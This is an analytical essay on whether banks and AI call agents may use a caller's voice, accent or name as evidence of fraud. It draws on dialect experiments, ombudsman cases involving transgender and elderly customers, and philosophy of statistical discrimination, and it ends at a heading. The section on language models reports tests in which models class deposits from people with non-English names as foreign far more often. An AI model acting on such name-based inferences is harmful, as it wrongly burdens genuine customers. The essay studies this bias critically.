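An accent can trigger the same kind of suspicion within seconds. In *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) tested whether landlords around San Francisco would respond to dialect alone. Baugh, who is African American and grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, can speak African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a dialect associated with Mexican Americans) and Standard American English. Baugh phoned each landlord three times, at least half an hour apart, using a different dialect, name and return number each time but opening with the same sentence about the apartment advertised in the newspaper.

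The table shows how often the calls led to an appointment to view the apartment.

| Area | White residents | African American Vernacular | Chicano English | Standard American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 32% | 79% | 62% | 58% |
| Oakland | 33% | 72% | 58% | 69% |
| San Francisco | 54% | 64% | 53% | 72% |
| Palo Alto | 85% | 48% | 32% | 63% |
| Woodside | 95% | 29% | 22% | 70% |

In Woodside, Baugh got an appointment more than three times as often when he spoke Standard American English as when he spoke Chicano English. In East Palo Alto, where white residents were a minority, he had the most success with the African American dialect. Baugh made every call himself, so differences between speakers can't explain the results, but the results do depend on how he performed each dialect.

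Purnell and colleagues tested how listeners heard Baugh's three dialects by playing recordings of him and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who guessed each speaker's ethnicity and sex. Most took Baugh for an African American man, a Latino man or a white man, depending on the dialect. When he spoke Chicano English, 91% of the answers classified him as a Latino man. Purnell and colleagues counted these answers as correct because they matched the dialect, but they were wrong about Baugh himself. If a customer used all three dialects when calling a bank, an AI agent that inferred origin in this way would take him for three different people.

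Listeners could often identify a speaker's dialect from the single word "hello", which lasted about four tenths of a second. Fifty white students in Delaware picked the right dialect out of three 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They recognised the standard "hello" 88% of the time and the Chicano one 80%, but the African American one only 46%, and they mistook that one for standard almost as often. How soon a listener's prejudice takes effect may therefore depend on the dialect.

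Later studies found similar treatment of callers seeking housing and medical care. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Prof looks at housing access* (2001) reports a study by the sociologist Douglas Massey in which African American callers had less access to rental housing than white callers, and women had less than men. Poor African American women had the least access. OnLabor's *The Sound of Discrimination* describes a 2019 study in which callers who sounded Black were more likely to be told that a paediatrician's office was not taking new patients.

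These experiments measured access to a home or a doctor. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of who passes a bank's identity check by phone, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Landlords also had more room to act on a first impression than a call-centre worker following a script. How much room an AI agent has depends on whether its tools enforce the script.

### Why a name does not predict an accent

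An agent with no opinion about Nigerians or Armenians as groups might still expect a caller's accent to match their surname. That expectation is unreliable because people usually inherit their surnames but learn their accents. Purnell and colleagues note that people learn the features of a dialect and that many speak more than one.

After a family migrates, a surname can stop predicting an accent within a generation. If Chinedu Okafor's parents moved from Lagos to Houston before he was born, he probably sounds like other people from Houston, and an agent that expects a Nigerian accent will be suspicious of the real customer. His cousin, who moved at 30, may have the same surname and a strong Nigerian accent.

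Someone who takes a spouse's English surname may have an accent that the name doesn't suggest. A wowho grew up in Lagos as Margaret Okafor may have become Margaret Wilson when she married, and her first name is no clue because many Nigerians have English first names. Adoption can have a similar effect. A child adopted from Korea at 12 by a family called Wilson may keep a Korean accent for life, though one adopted as a baby will grow up sounding like the Wilsons.

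A customer's accent can change from one call to the next. Few people can switch as completely as Baugh, but many speak more formally to a bank than to a friend, and some slip back into a home dialect when they are upset. The agent may also misidentify the accent, as Qwen3-Omni usually did.

### What language models infer from names

A transcript-based agent can't hear an accent, but it reads the account holder's name and often the payee's. The clearest evidence of how models treat such names comes from mortgage lending. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as assistants to loan officers. In one experiment, they added a deposit to an applicant's bank statement, labelled only as an electronic credit from a named person, and asked the model which deposits, if any, "could be of foreign origin". They used ten names each in English, Spanish, French, Arabic,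 Hindi and Chinese, combining common given names and surnames.

The models classed 15.7% of deposits from people with English names as foreign, compared with 74.0% of deposits from people with other names. The rate was 46.4% for Spanish and French names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, and four of the models classed every one of those as foreign. The gap was even wider for company names. But a person called Zhang Wei may bank in Ohio, and nothing else in the label indicated where the money came from.

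The headline figures look worse than what an ordinary bank would see, for two reasons. Toles and colleagues asked which deposits *could* be foreign, which encourages a model to include doubtful cases. They also used names in Arabic or Chinese script, which would rarely appear on a US bank statement and was itself a reason for suspicion. When they wrote the same names in Latin letters, which is a fairer comparison, the rate fell to 52.9%, still more than three times the rate for English names.

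The models differed greatly on non-English names written in Latin letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them as foreign, but it also flagged 40% of the English names. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the non-English names. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 70% of the Chinese names but no Arabic or Hindi ones. DeepSeek and Kimi flagged every Chinese name, even though Chinese companies make both models.

Toles and colleagues reduced the effect by having the model rate its confidence in each deposit from 1 to 5 and keeping only those it rated 5, a score meant to require no assumptions. The average gap between English names and other names in their native scripts fell from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points. For names in Latin letters, it fell from 52.9% to about 4%. Most of those classifications evidently rested on assumptions that the models could identify when prompted.

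A lender may ask for more paperwork on deposits labelled foreign, even if it doesn't consider them fraudulent. Those requests would then fall mainly on applicants who receive money from people with non-English names. An agent handling Margaret's transfer could likewise infer from the name Zhang Wei that a new payee is abroad, and treat a payment to a neighbour as an international one.

Other tests found much smaller effects. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models short cases from ten fields, including lending, insurance and customer service, and changed only the name or another demographic detail. This changed 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym affected about 5%, so the demographic effect was no larger than noise. A person's credentials mattered more, especially in finance, where swapping the source of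 an investment tip changed 22.6% of recommendations.

*Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) reports that varying one protected attribute changed 0.58% to 6.05% of outputs, depending on the model. The effect of names on call-centre software may be somewhat larger. Basu and Chakraborty cite tests of 18 models on contact-centre work in which 5.4% to 13% of answers changed between versions of an input that should have received the same answer.

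Small open models also associate names with age and sex. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had them choose which of two first names best fitted a sentence, such as one about starting high school. The models consistently preferred some kinds of name, but the order of the names influenced their choices more than any characteristic of the names did. This is weak evidence about current agents, which don't have to choose between two names.

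The MortarBench results and those of Basu and Chakraborty are compatible if names matter most when a model has little other information. In MortarBench the name was the only clue to the answer, while in Basu and Chakraborty's cases the model also had the applicant's qualifications or finances and mostly decided on those. A phone agent that only checks whether a caller's answers match the record is closer to Basu and Chakraborty's cases. A bank would have more reason to worry about an agent that judges whether "anything seems unusual" about a caller, because that task is closer to MortarBench.

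A test of this size also cannot rule out an effect that would matter to a large bank. Basu and Chakraborty had about 110 decisions for each field and type of change. If a name altered 1% of an agent's decisions, a sample of 110 would usually contain one such case or none. Among 100,000 calls from customers with distrusted names, the same rate would affect 1,000.

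## Which genuine customers are wrongly stopped

In November 2022, a Lloyds Bank customer phoned from Jordan about a payment and passed the bank's security checks. An employee then blocked her account because her voice did not fit the name and title on it, and she flew home to the UK early to get it unblocked. She complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. Its decision, *DRN-4648213* (2024), is probably the fullest public account of a genuine customer being refused because of how they sounded.

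### The Lloyds case

The customer, called Miss A in the decision, is transgender. She had told Lloyds in advance about the trip, which was to visit her parents, who were very ill and whom she had not seen for seven years. On November 23 she tried five times in about an hour to send US dollars to her own account in Jordan. Each attempt failed because roaming problems on her phone stopped her from completing the two-factor check. She phoned Lloyds, and staff put through a payment of $11,284, but another team cancelled it because it lacked a code that all payments to Jordan need.

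On November 28 she phoned several times, and staff passed her from one department to another. Lloyds flagged the payment for a security check because it was a second attempt, and she passed the check. Later that day Lloyds flagged it again and tried to ring her but couldn't get through. In the afternoon she reached the debit card fraud team. The employee who answered called her "Sir", asked about the transfer and the account, put her on hold, and then told her to take photo ID to a branch. She asked how she could do that from abroad, and the employee repeated the instruction. After the call, the employee blocked the whole account.

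Miss A bought a new flight and showed her ID at her branch on December 5. Lloyds removed the block, but staff asked her inappropriate questions about her transition and pressed her to add a note about it to her account.

Lloyds had some grounds for caution, including repeated attempts to send money abroad and a phone that nobody could reach. The ombudsman accepted both flags on the payment as legitimate. But Lloyds confirmed that the employee had blocked the account only because of the customer's voice.

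Lloyds offered £75, and an investigator at the ombudsman service recommended £500. The ombudsman awarded £750 for distress and inconvenience, £327.20 for the flight and £148.91 for the calls. She found no malice, and no evidence that staff had intentionally treated Miss A differently because of her race or because she is transgender. A belief about how a "Miss" should sound was enough for the employee to block the account, without any hostility to trans people, and equality law can apply even where nobody meant to discriminate.

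### The ombudsman's four reasons

The ombudsman wrote that comparing a customer's voice with a range typical of one gender is "no basis" for identifying a security risk, and gave four reasons. Together they make a good case against blocking an account, but not all of them show that a mismatch is uninformative.

Pitch varies widely within any gender because of genetics, hormones, surgery and ageing, and this variation leads a bank to flag more genuine customers. *Effects of Acoustic Perception of Gender on Nonsampling Errors in Telephone Surveys* (McCulloch, 2012) describes measurements of 27 university staff in which the men's and women's pitch ranges overlapped considerably. A mismatch between voice and recorded gender is still some evidence of an impostor unless genuine customers show one as often as impostors do.

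The ombudsman also argued that the wide range of gender identities makes the comparison "virtually meaningless". That is an overstatement for a bank's customers as a whole, since most customers with the title "Miss" sound like women to most listeners. But for someone like Miss A, the comparison can mislead. Suppose listeners take her for a man on 90% of her calls, while 40% of impostors' calls show a mismatch, as at the illustrative bank. The likelihood ratio on her account is then 40% divided by 90%, or about 0.4. On those figures, the voice the employee heard was evidence that the caller was Miss A, because it cut the odds of an impostor by more than half.

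The ombudsman added that even a failsafe way of matching voice to gender would probably not work against fraud, because people of all genders commit it and technology can alter a voice. The first reason doesn't support that conclusion, because the check depends on whether the caller's sex differs from the victim's, and it often will whatever the thief's sex. A failsafe method would never flag a genuine customer, so every caller it flagged would be someone else, though perhaps a customer's husband rather than a thief.

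Such a method would still miss impostors of the same sex as the customer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5085336* (2024), a caller pretending to be a TSB customer, Mr W, tried to pay £2,600 to Mr W's son. The ombudsman compared the call with recordings of both men and concluded that the caller was probably the son. TSB correctly recognised that the caller wasn't Mr W, but a check on sex alone would have let him through. The point about altered voices is stronger, because an impostor can use software to make their voice fit the customer's record.

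The remaining reason is that an employee's judgement of a voice is subjective. This matters little for most voices, since the four listeners in the study by Llimona and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, but it matters more for voices that are not clearly male or female. *From internal echoes to sharing experiences* (2026) notes that pitch alone doesn't determine whether a voice sounds male or female, and that listeners' experience and expectations also affect what they hear.

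Software would judge voices more consistently than human operators, but a customer it wrongly stops could find it harder to get through by calling again. VICE's *Bank Security Measures Are Making Life Difficult for Trans Customers*, from about 2017, describes how an operator at the Canadian bank BMO refused to let Julien Johnson into an account because of a deep voice. Johnson called again and got a more sympathetic operator, which may not be possible if a single AI model answers every call.

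### Similar cases since 2011

Customers have reported experiences like Miss A's for more than a decade. In 2011 a gay man in Vancouver told Xtra Magazine that a call-centre worker at TD, another Canadian bank, had mistaken his voice for a woman's and denied him access to his account. Around 2014, two trans women in Toronto told the magazine that TD had also locked them out. One had answered the security questions correctly, and the other said the employee never asked any. A TD manager defended "voice authentication" as one of the bank's best practices against fraud.

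PinkNews' *Bank ordered to pay compensation after mistaking trans woman for ‘fraud’* (2015) reported that the ombudsman in the UK had awarded the customer £500. Santander blocked Drew Dalziel's account in July 2017 after she phoned to query a charge. The bank told her that gender was part of its security checks, according to PinkNews' *Trans woman’s bank account blocked because she ‘sounded like a man’* (2017). Hornet's *This Trans Woman’s Bank Account Was Frozen* describes how Santander blocked Sophia Reis's account in August 2018 after she tried to send £72 to a friend. HSBC repeatedly refused Ellen Westerleigh by phone in 2019, even though she had answered every security question correctly.

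Firms have also refused very small requests. In a case study from the Financial Ombudsman Service, a trans woman named Lucy phoned a catalogue shopping company to ask for her balance. She answered every question correctly, but the call handler said she had a male voice, asked to speak to the real account holder and ended the call. The company offered £25 off her next order and later agreed to pay £700. The ombudsman said the handler should have asked more security questions. Extra questions would have been kinder to Lucy, but they are weak protection against a thief who has bought the answers.

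Genuine customers can also be stopped because of how old they sound. In July 2022 Santander stopped a payment of just under £1,000 by a customer called Mr F, then blocked all his accounts because his voice "didn't appear to match his age". The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4088674* (2023) records that he answered every question correctly. When the bank told him it had recently asked him to visit a branch, he pointed out that this had happened in 2021, which the ombudsman doubted a fraudster would have known. The ombudsman accepted that Santander could stop the payment, but not that it could block the accounts over "the age of a voice", and awarded Mr F £200.

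In most of these cases, staff were stricter than a cautious rule would require. A BMO call-centre worker told VICE that comparing the voice with the listed gender was standard procedure, but that a mismatch alone should not lead to a refusal, and correct answers to further questions should remove the suspicion. VICE suggests that staff might refuse callers anyway because they can lose their jobs for letting an impostor in, but rarely for turning away a genuine customer. A firm could give an AI agent the same incentive by penalising false acceptances much more heavily than false refusals.

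### How common such voices are

These cases became known because someone complained, so they don't show how often banks make this mistake. No bank appears to have published a rate. The best substitute estimates come from telephone surveys whose interviewers recorded each person's sex from their voice.

McCulloch reports 28 polls from 2008 to 2010 in which interviewers recorded the respondent's gender after hearing only a few words, and respondents stated their own gender at the end. The two records differed in 8.3% of 25,138 interviews. Some of these differences may be typing errors, but there are far too many for transgender respondents to account for most of them. An agent that listens to a whole call should do better, since McCulloch found in a separate experiment that listeners became more accurate as they heard more speech.

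Such mistakes may affect women more often than men. McCulloch cites a 1976 experiment by Coleman in which students correctly identified 98% of the men but only 79% of the women. In another experiment, listeners were especially inaccurate about women with low voices.

A customer's voice can also change after they open an account. Women's voices typically deepen with age, especially after menopause. McCulloch lists other causes of change, including hormone treatment, heavy smoking, vocal strain, laryngitis and lack of sleep, and the ombudsman in Lucy's case added some kinds of surgery. Margaret is 71 and could have a low voice for several of these reasons.

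Transgender people face much higher rates of error. Lagos's *Transgender women's and men's health outcomes* uses a large US health survey from 2014 and 2015 in which interviewers classified people's sex by voice and later asked whether they were transgender. The interviewers classified over 60% of trans women as men, and a similar share of trans men as women. They misclassified Black trans men more often than any other group.

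Papeleu, Oates and colleagues (2025) surveyed 197 people for *Voice-related challenges experienced by transgender and gender diverse individuals in Belgium*. Others had addressed 175 of them incorrectly, by their own account, and 140 of the 175 said it had happened on the phone, more than in any other setting. The participants were volunteers, and many probably heard about the survey from clinics, speech therapists or community groups, so people who have trouble with their voices may have been more likely to take part. Neither survey was about banks.

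Whether a bank wrongly stops a trans customer also depends on the details in its records. A trans woman whose voice sounds male will match a record that still lists her as "Mr", and she may start to fail the check when the bank corrects it. Dalziel told Santander in March 2017 that she was transitioning, and the bank changed the gender in its database. It blocked her four months later. The opposite happened to Enok Ripley, a trans customer of BMO. Ripley's voice had deepened with hormone therapy and no longer matched the old legal name that BMO still had on file.

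### How the false flags divide

A cold or a bad night's sleep can make almost anyone sound unusual on a single call, but a customer with a permanently low voice may fail the check on nearly every call. An overall error rate doesn't show whether the same customers are being stopped repeatedly.

Suppose 2% of genuine calls show a mismatch, as at the illustrative bank, but 1% of customers have a mismatch on 90% of their calls. If all customers call equally often, the false flags divide as follows.

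| | The 1% | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine calls | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Share flagged | 90% | 1.1% |
| False flags | 8,991 | 10,989 |
| Share of all false flags | 45% | 55% |

The 1% receive 45% of the false flags, and the bank flags them about 81 times as often as everyone else. A customer in that group who phones once a month will get about 11 flags a year, while any other customer who phones as often will get one roughly every seven and a half years.

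The 90% is an assumption that Lagos's figures can't confirm. Those figures could mean that listeners nearly always mishear about 60% of trans women and seldom mishear the rest, or that they mishear every trans woman about 60% of the time. If the true rate for the 1% were 60%, that group would still receive 30% of the false flags, and its members would be falsely flagged about 42 times as often as everyone else.

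Better software could distribute false flags more unequally. If a new model halved the errors for everyone else but still misheard the 1% on 90% of calls, the overall rate would fall from 2% to about 1.4%. The bank could fairly report an improvement, but the 1% would now receive 62% of the false flags.

### What an extra check costs

In many of these cases, flagged customers had to go to a branch to give one more proof of identity. The extra check may take less than a minute when customers can approve it in an app.

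Customers who rely on the phone may be the least able to replace a call with a visit. In a University of Bristol survey, 53% of disabled people reported difficulty getting to a bank branch. Mr F had mobility problems, which Santander had known about since 2021, and his branch was about 23 miles away. BMO told Ripley to visit the branch that had opened the account, thousands of kilometres from Ripley's home in Montreal.

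A branch visit also doesn't help a customer without suitable ID. According to IBTimes' *Transgender woman locked out of Santander account*, Dalziel could not show her passport because it was being updated with her new name and gender. She borrowed money from relatives for a week, until The Telegraph contacted the bank. Sloane (2018) quotes a report that Reis could not pay for groceries.

Being locked out of an account can cause a customer money problems even when the bank was right to block it. TSB had reasonable grounds to block Mr W's account, and in February 2023 it offered to post him a security code so that he could identify himself by phone. When he tried to regain access ten months later, staff had forgotten that option. They insisted that he come to a branch even though he was seriously ill, and he fell behind on his care home fees. TSB finally sent the code in May 2024, and he used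 it to identify himself.

Repeated challenges add to the harm. According to PinkNews' *Trans woman in battle with bank*, Westerleigh told the local news site NottinghamshireLive that HSBC had challenged her voice three or four times and that she now felt uncomfortable phoning. Ripley left the account suspended for about a month because dealing with it was too upsetting. Lucy, who had been through similar incidents, barely left home for a week.

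Each challenge also pressures the customer to explain their voice. A trans customer may have to tell a stranger about their transition, and someone who has had throat cancer may have to discuss their surgery. The explanation doesn't prove anything, since an impostor could give the same one. In Miss A's case, the ombudsman wrote that no customer should have to disclose that they are transgender to get fair treatment.

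If a bank blocked every flagged account, these costs could easily exceed the fraud it prevented. The bank in the example flags about 50 genuine callers for each impostor. Mr F received £200, the smallest of these awards for a misjudged voice. Paying that amount to all 50 callers would cost £10,000, while the payment at stake on Margaret's account is $3,000. Most customers would never claim compensation, but they would still be inconvenienced.

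App approval would avoid most of this, provided the customer's phone works. Miss A's trouble began when hers didn't.

### Would a note on the account solve it?

Some banks have offered to record that a customer's voice may not match their other details. TD told VICE that if a customer chose to tell the bank they were transgender, it could add a note, and staff would then stop using the customer's voice as a security measure.

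A note on the account lets the customer explain once instead of on every call. The bank loses almost nothing by adding one, because a mismatch isn't a sign of fraud if the customer's own voice usually fails the check.

Bank staff have not always acted on information the bank already held. Westerleigh said of her transition, "It is in my file", but HSBC staff kept challenging her. The bank in the 2015 case had held a record of the customer's transition for three years. After Dalziel's complaint, Santander said it had a process for customers who were transitioning but had not followed it.

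Notes can also expire. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4558117* (2024), Santander had recorded a note of a password that its staff were supposed to give when they phoned a customer. The note expired after a year, and when staff phoned her in 2023 they couldn't give it. Santander has since introduced notes with no end date. An AI agent could check for such a note on every call, which would make it more reliable than a busy employee as long as the note is still on file.

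The wording of a note on a customer's account can also cause harm. One of the Toronto customers said TD had, without her consent, marked all her accounts to show that she was "a deep-voiced transsexual". The other said her branch manager had insisted on a similar note. TD denied putting information on customers' profiles that outed them.

A neutral instruction such as "do not use voice to assess this caller" would reveal much less. A bank could offer it to anyone without asking why, including customers who are hoarse or sound unusually young. But it would help only customers who knew to ask for it, and many wouldn't learn about the check until they failed it.

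## Would an accurate expectation be fair to use?

Suppose a bank measured its own calls and found that a voice that doesn't fit the record points to an impostor often enough to catch thieves its other checks miss. Suppose its agent responds to a mismatch only by asking for one more proof of identity. The agent would still stop Margaret, with her low voice, more often than a customer whose voice suits her title, and better data can't show whether that is fair to her.

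### Statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination means using a generalisation about a group as evidence about one of its members, and treating that person differently because of it. The idea comes from economics, where Arrow (1971), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, and Edmund Phelps, in a 1972 paper, wanted to explain how employers could pay two groups differently without disliking either.

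In Phelps's version, an employer has to estimate a worker's ability from a test score, which is partly luck, and the average ability of the worker's group. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two. If the score gets a weight of 60% and the group average 40%, a worker who scores 70 and comes from a group averaging 60 gets an estimate of 66. A worker with the same score from a group averaging 50 gets 62. The employer has made no statistical mistake, yet two people with identical scores get different wages. A more reliable test would get more weight, which would shrink the gap.

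An agent that assumes some groups commit more fraud reasons as this employer does, with security answers in place of the test. The comparison doesn't apply to an agent that reacts to a mismatch between the caller's voice and the customer's record, because it doesn't need a view about which groups commit more fraud.

That difference matters morally if Mogensen's argument about police work in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* is right. Mogensen counts it as profiling when officers scrutinise people because they expect a group to include more offenders. Looking for a South Asian man because a victim described the mugger as South Asian isn't profiling in this sense, since officers could do it while believing that South Asians rarely mug anyone. Mogensen's principle is that it is wrong, unless something outweighs it, to judge what someone deserves by a trait when they are responsible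 neither for having it nor for its being used against them. The mugger is responsible for the police looking for a South Asian man, and an impostor who claims to be Margaret is likewise responsible for the agent comparing the caller with Margaret's record.

So a mismatch check may pass a test that a group prior fails. But the analogy with a witness description is weak in one respect, because the victim saw the mugger, whereas nobody told the bank what Margaret sounds like. The bank infers her pitch from her title by generalising about women, and she isn't responsible for being an exception.

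### The case for using it

Risse and Zeckhauser's *Racial Profiling* (2004) is the most developed defence of acting on such generalisations, though it concerns police stops. They assume that membership of some racial groups correlates with some crimes, and that profiling prevents more crime than other measures would for the same money and disruption. If either assumption fails, they regard profiling as plainly illegitimate. They also doubt that their argument applies in areas such as employment, where there is time to learn more about each person. A phone call allows more time for that than a roadside stop, but less than a job application.

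A bank could similarly argue that fraud harms customers, that the mismatch is informative, that the check is brief, and that an agent ignoring this evidence leaves victims unprotected.

If a thief empties Margaret's account, she is worse off than a customer who spends a minute proving who she is. But the thief would be the one wronging Margaret, while the bank would be wronging the other customer. Many philosophers think a duty not to wrong people takes priority over a duty to protect them from others. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that if profiling is discrimination in the objectionable sense, the right not to suffer it is stronger than the right to protection from crime. They deny that profiling is discrimination in that sense, because they reserve the term for treatment that aims at oppression or helps to maintain it. A bank could also reply that it holds Margaret's money and has promised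 to keep it safe, so letting a thief take it would break a promise to her.

Even if the mismatch is informative, one could object that the information is about other people and that a bank should judge Margaret as an individual. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals doesn't rule out generalisations. On his account, people are individuals in the sense that matters because they shape their own lives, and respecting that means giving due weight to the choices that made them who they are. An employer fails to do this if he rejects an applicant over an old conviction despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation, but not if he considers both. Eidelson argues that the same holds for race. In his view, respect may require someone to consider more information, but never to ignore facts that are true and relevant.

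This argument works well against expectations based on group membership. An agent that distrusts Chinedu Okafor because of his surname, and overlooks his twenty years of honest banking, ignores what he has made of himself. The argument applies less to Margaret's call, because the agent is checking her identity rather than judging her character, and neither her voice nor her mother's maiden name reveals anything she chose.

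Calling the voice "merely statistical" doesn't set it apart from other evidence of identity. Liu and Liang (2020) point out that evidence which seems personal often rests on statistics too. Hearing someone call another person "sweetie" suggests that they are a couple only because couples are usually the ones who talk that way. A correct security answer may be stronger evidence than the voice, but it is also statistical, since customers know the answers more often than strangers do.

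The third premise, that the check is brief, is true of a single check, but the same person may be checked many times. Risse and Zeckhauser discuss Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist in New Jersey whom state troopers stopped more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000 as he drove to work. By his account, he never got a ticket. They concede that the benefits to Black Americans in general can't justify the stops to Randolph, who probably gained nothing from them. Only a very urgent need could, such as that of a neighbourhood where crime has driven out ordinary business. Few banks could claim such an urgent need for the calls they receive.

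Risse and Zeckhauser argue that profiling itself causes less harm than it seems to. They suggest that in a society without racism, people would hardly mind if the police used race as a clue. They also suggest that if a court banned profiling but left the rest of American racism in place, Black Americans would be only slightly better off. They think most of the hurt comes from the surrounding injustice, which a police stop brings to mind. They admit that they can't prove this, and Mogensen finds it implausible. Their argument fits some of what happened to Miss A, the trans customer whom Lloyds locked out of her account while she was abroad. An employee's "Sir" would probably hurt less in a world where nobody else doubted her. But a blocked account and an unplanned flight would be a serious burden to anyone in any society.

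### If nobody knows

An AI agent can make the check much less hurtful than Lloyds did. It could ask the customer for approval in the bank's app, using the same words it uses with everyone, and never mention the customer's voice.

Critics who object to profiling because of its effects have trouble with this case. Mogensen reviews several of them. Randall Kennedy stresses the resentment that profiling causes, Annabelle Lever the way it publicly links Black people with crime, and Deborah Hellman the demeaning message it sends. All of these effects seem to depend on people knowing about the profiling. Mogensen reports that Eidelson accepts that there might be no substantial objection to profiling if it were both secret and entirely harmless. Most opponents of profiling would still call it wrong.

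Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account also starts from harm but gives a more detailed way to weigh it. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) describes it as resting on people's welfare, on extra concern for those who are worse off, and on what people deserve. A bank that followed it would give more weight to a minute lost by a disabled customer who depends on the phone than to one lost by somebody with three other ways to pay. It would also give more weight to a theft of $3,000 if the victim is a poor pensioner, so the account doesn't automatically favour the people the bank stops. *Harmless discrimination* (2015) rejects any such approach, arguing that discrimination can be wrong even when it harms nobody.

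A bank may never need to settle that dispute, because this kind of secret is hard to keep. A customer who has to prove her identity on every call will start to wonder why when she learns that her sister never does. The concealment then delays her resentment and adds to it.

### Is there another way to protect the victim?

The last premise is the weakest. An agent that ignores the caller's voice leaves victims unprotected only if nothing else would protect them. Risse and Zeckhauser apply the same standard to their own argument, requiring profiling to do better than the alternatives and not just better than nothing.

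One alternative is to check everyone. They reject that for highways, where the police can't search every car, but treat airports as a special case because relatively few people pass through, travelers know what to expect, and each can see that others go through the same thing. Checking payments to new payees is more like checking travelers at an airport than drivers on a highway. The bank can announce that it will ask for app approval on every such payment above some amount, and software can send millions of these requests at little cost. Margaret would then get the same request as everyone else.

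This leaves some gaps, such as a customer whose phone isn't working, or a son who has his mother's phone and passcode. The argument for listening to the voice is strongest in these cases. It supports doing so only for risky payments when no other checks are left, and it doesn't justify doubting Margaret when she asks for her balance.

### Whether the stakes change what to believe

Other philosophers think the trouble begins when the bank concludes that the caller is an impostor, before it acts on that conclusion. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Rima Basu discusses a diner who is hurrying to leave a restaurant, knows that 90% of its valets are Black, and assumes that a Black man standing outside is one of them. The man is another customer waiting for his car. The diner seems to have followed the evidence and still wronged the man.

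Basu's answer is moral encroachment, a view that Sarah Moss and others share in various forms. On this view, how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on how morally bad it would be to be wrong. Basu starts from a case about money, in which you could pay in a cheque on Friday but your wife thinks the bank is open on Saturday. If little depends on when you deposit it, her word is enough. If a late deposit means overdraft fees, her word no longer seems enough, and you should check. Likewise, a belief should need stronger evidence when a mistake would insult someone in a way that people like them face all the time.

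However, the restaurant case may not need this explanation. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020) summarizes Gardiner's opposing view that racist beliefs fail because the evidence doesn't support them, often because of an error in statistical reasoning. The diner has made such an error, since 90% of valets being Black doesn't mean that 90% of the Black men outside are valets. If the restaurant has ten valets, nine of them Black, and thirty Black male customers, then a Black man at the door has a 9 in 39 chance of being a valet, or about 23%. A bank makes the same mistake if it learns that 40% of fraudulent calls show a mismatch and concludes that a mismatched caller is probably a fraudster.

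A proper test of moral encroachment needs a case where the evidence is good. If 90% of the callers a bank flags really are impostors, Gardiner's explanation no longer applies. Basu would presumably still want the agent to look for more evidence before treating Margaret as a thief, which it can do by asking for an extra proof of identity. Refusing her outright is much harder to defend. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* reaches a similar result without changing the standards of evidence, by arguing that the moral failure lies in not suspending judgment. It also questions favourable profiling, which for a bank would mean accepting a caller's identity because she sounds as expected.

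Babic and Johnson King (2023), however, in *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe cases in which conflicting moral considerations bear on the same belief. Margaret's call is one such case, because doubting the caller may insult Margaret, while trusting the caller may help someone rob her. Basu acknowledges that moral considerations might sometimes reduce the evidence a belief needs, and that it is hard to say when. The practical lesson for a bank is only that it should demand much stronger evidence before locking an account than before asking a question. It could also justify this simply by comparing the harm the two mistakes would do.

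### Who carries the burden

So far the argument has mixed together how large the burden is, who bears it and why. Comparing three imaginary banks can separate these questions. Each bank has 100,000 customers who phone ten times a year. Each uses a sign that catches the same number of impostors and wrongly flags 20,000 genuine calls a year. If an extra check takes 45 seconds, each bank's customers lose a total of 250 hours a year.

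Northern Bank flags a kind of static that can occur on any call. A customer can expect one false flag every five years. If the bank prevents enough fraud to justify this, it is hard to see what anyone could complain about.

At Southern Bank the sign is a permanent trait of 2,000 customers. The bank flags them on all ten of their calls each year and never wrongly flags the other 98,000. Each of the 2,000 loses only seven and a half minutes a year, so the objection can't be mainly about time. Part of the objection is that they bear the whole burden of a practice that benefits everyone. That alone may not make the practice unfair, since, as Risse and Zeckhauser note, people who live beside a runway put up with noise so that others can fly.

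The kind of trait also matters. If the 2,000 own an old model of phone, the bank could resolve the complaint by sending them new ones. If the trait is their voice, they can't easily change it, and other firms probably doubt them for the same reason. Mogensen argues that a minor unfairness becomes a serious one when it is part of a pattern of similar acts that together do great harm. He draws on Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage, whose wires together trap a bird that no single wire could hold. By this argument, the seven and a half minutes should be judged together with how other firms treat the same customers.

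At Eastern Bank the 2,000 are customers over 80, whom thieves target heavily. As at Southern Bank, the same people bear the burden every time, but here they asked for the extra checks, which protect their own savings. Risse and Zeckhauser hold that an unequal burden can be fair if the group that bears it gains overall. They are wary of deciding this on a group's behalf, and say that the police would need the democratic endorsement of the communities concerned. An 85-year-old customer at Eastern Bank who finds the checks insulting could still reasonably ask to opt out.

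Real customers with unusual voices are in the same position as Southern Bank's 2,000. A mismatch check protects them less than it protects anyone else. On an account like Miss A's, a thief could even pass the check more easily than she could. She might benefit a little if the bank's overall fraud losses fell, but it is hard to believe she would vote for the check. Risse and Zeckhauser reach a similar conclusion about screening Arabs for security. They can't see how the extra scrutiny would particularly benefit Arabs, so the argument from self-interest leaves Arabs' complaint unanswered.

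They also suggest that compensation could make an unequal burden fair. If Southern Bank paid $5 for each false flag, it would spend $100,000 a year, and each of the 2,000 wrongly flagged customers would get $50. All the bank's customers would then share the cost. Some of those flagged might gladly take the money, but others would feel that the bank was paying for permission to doubt them.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

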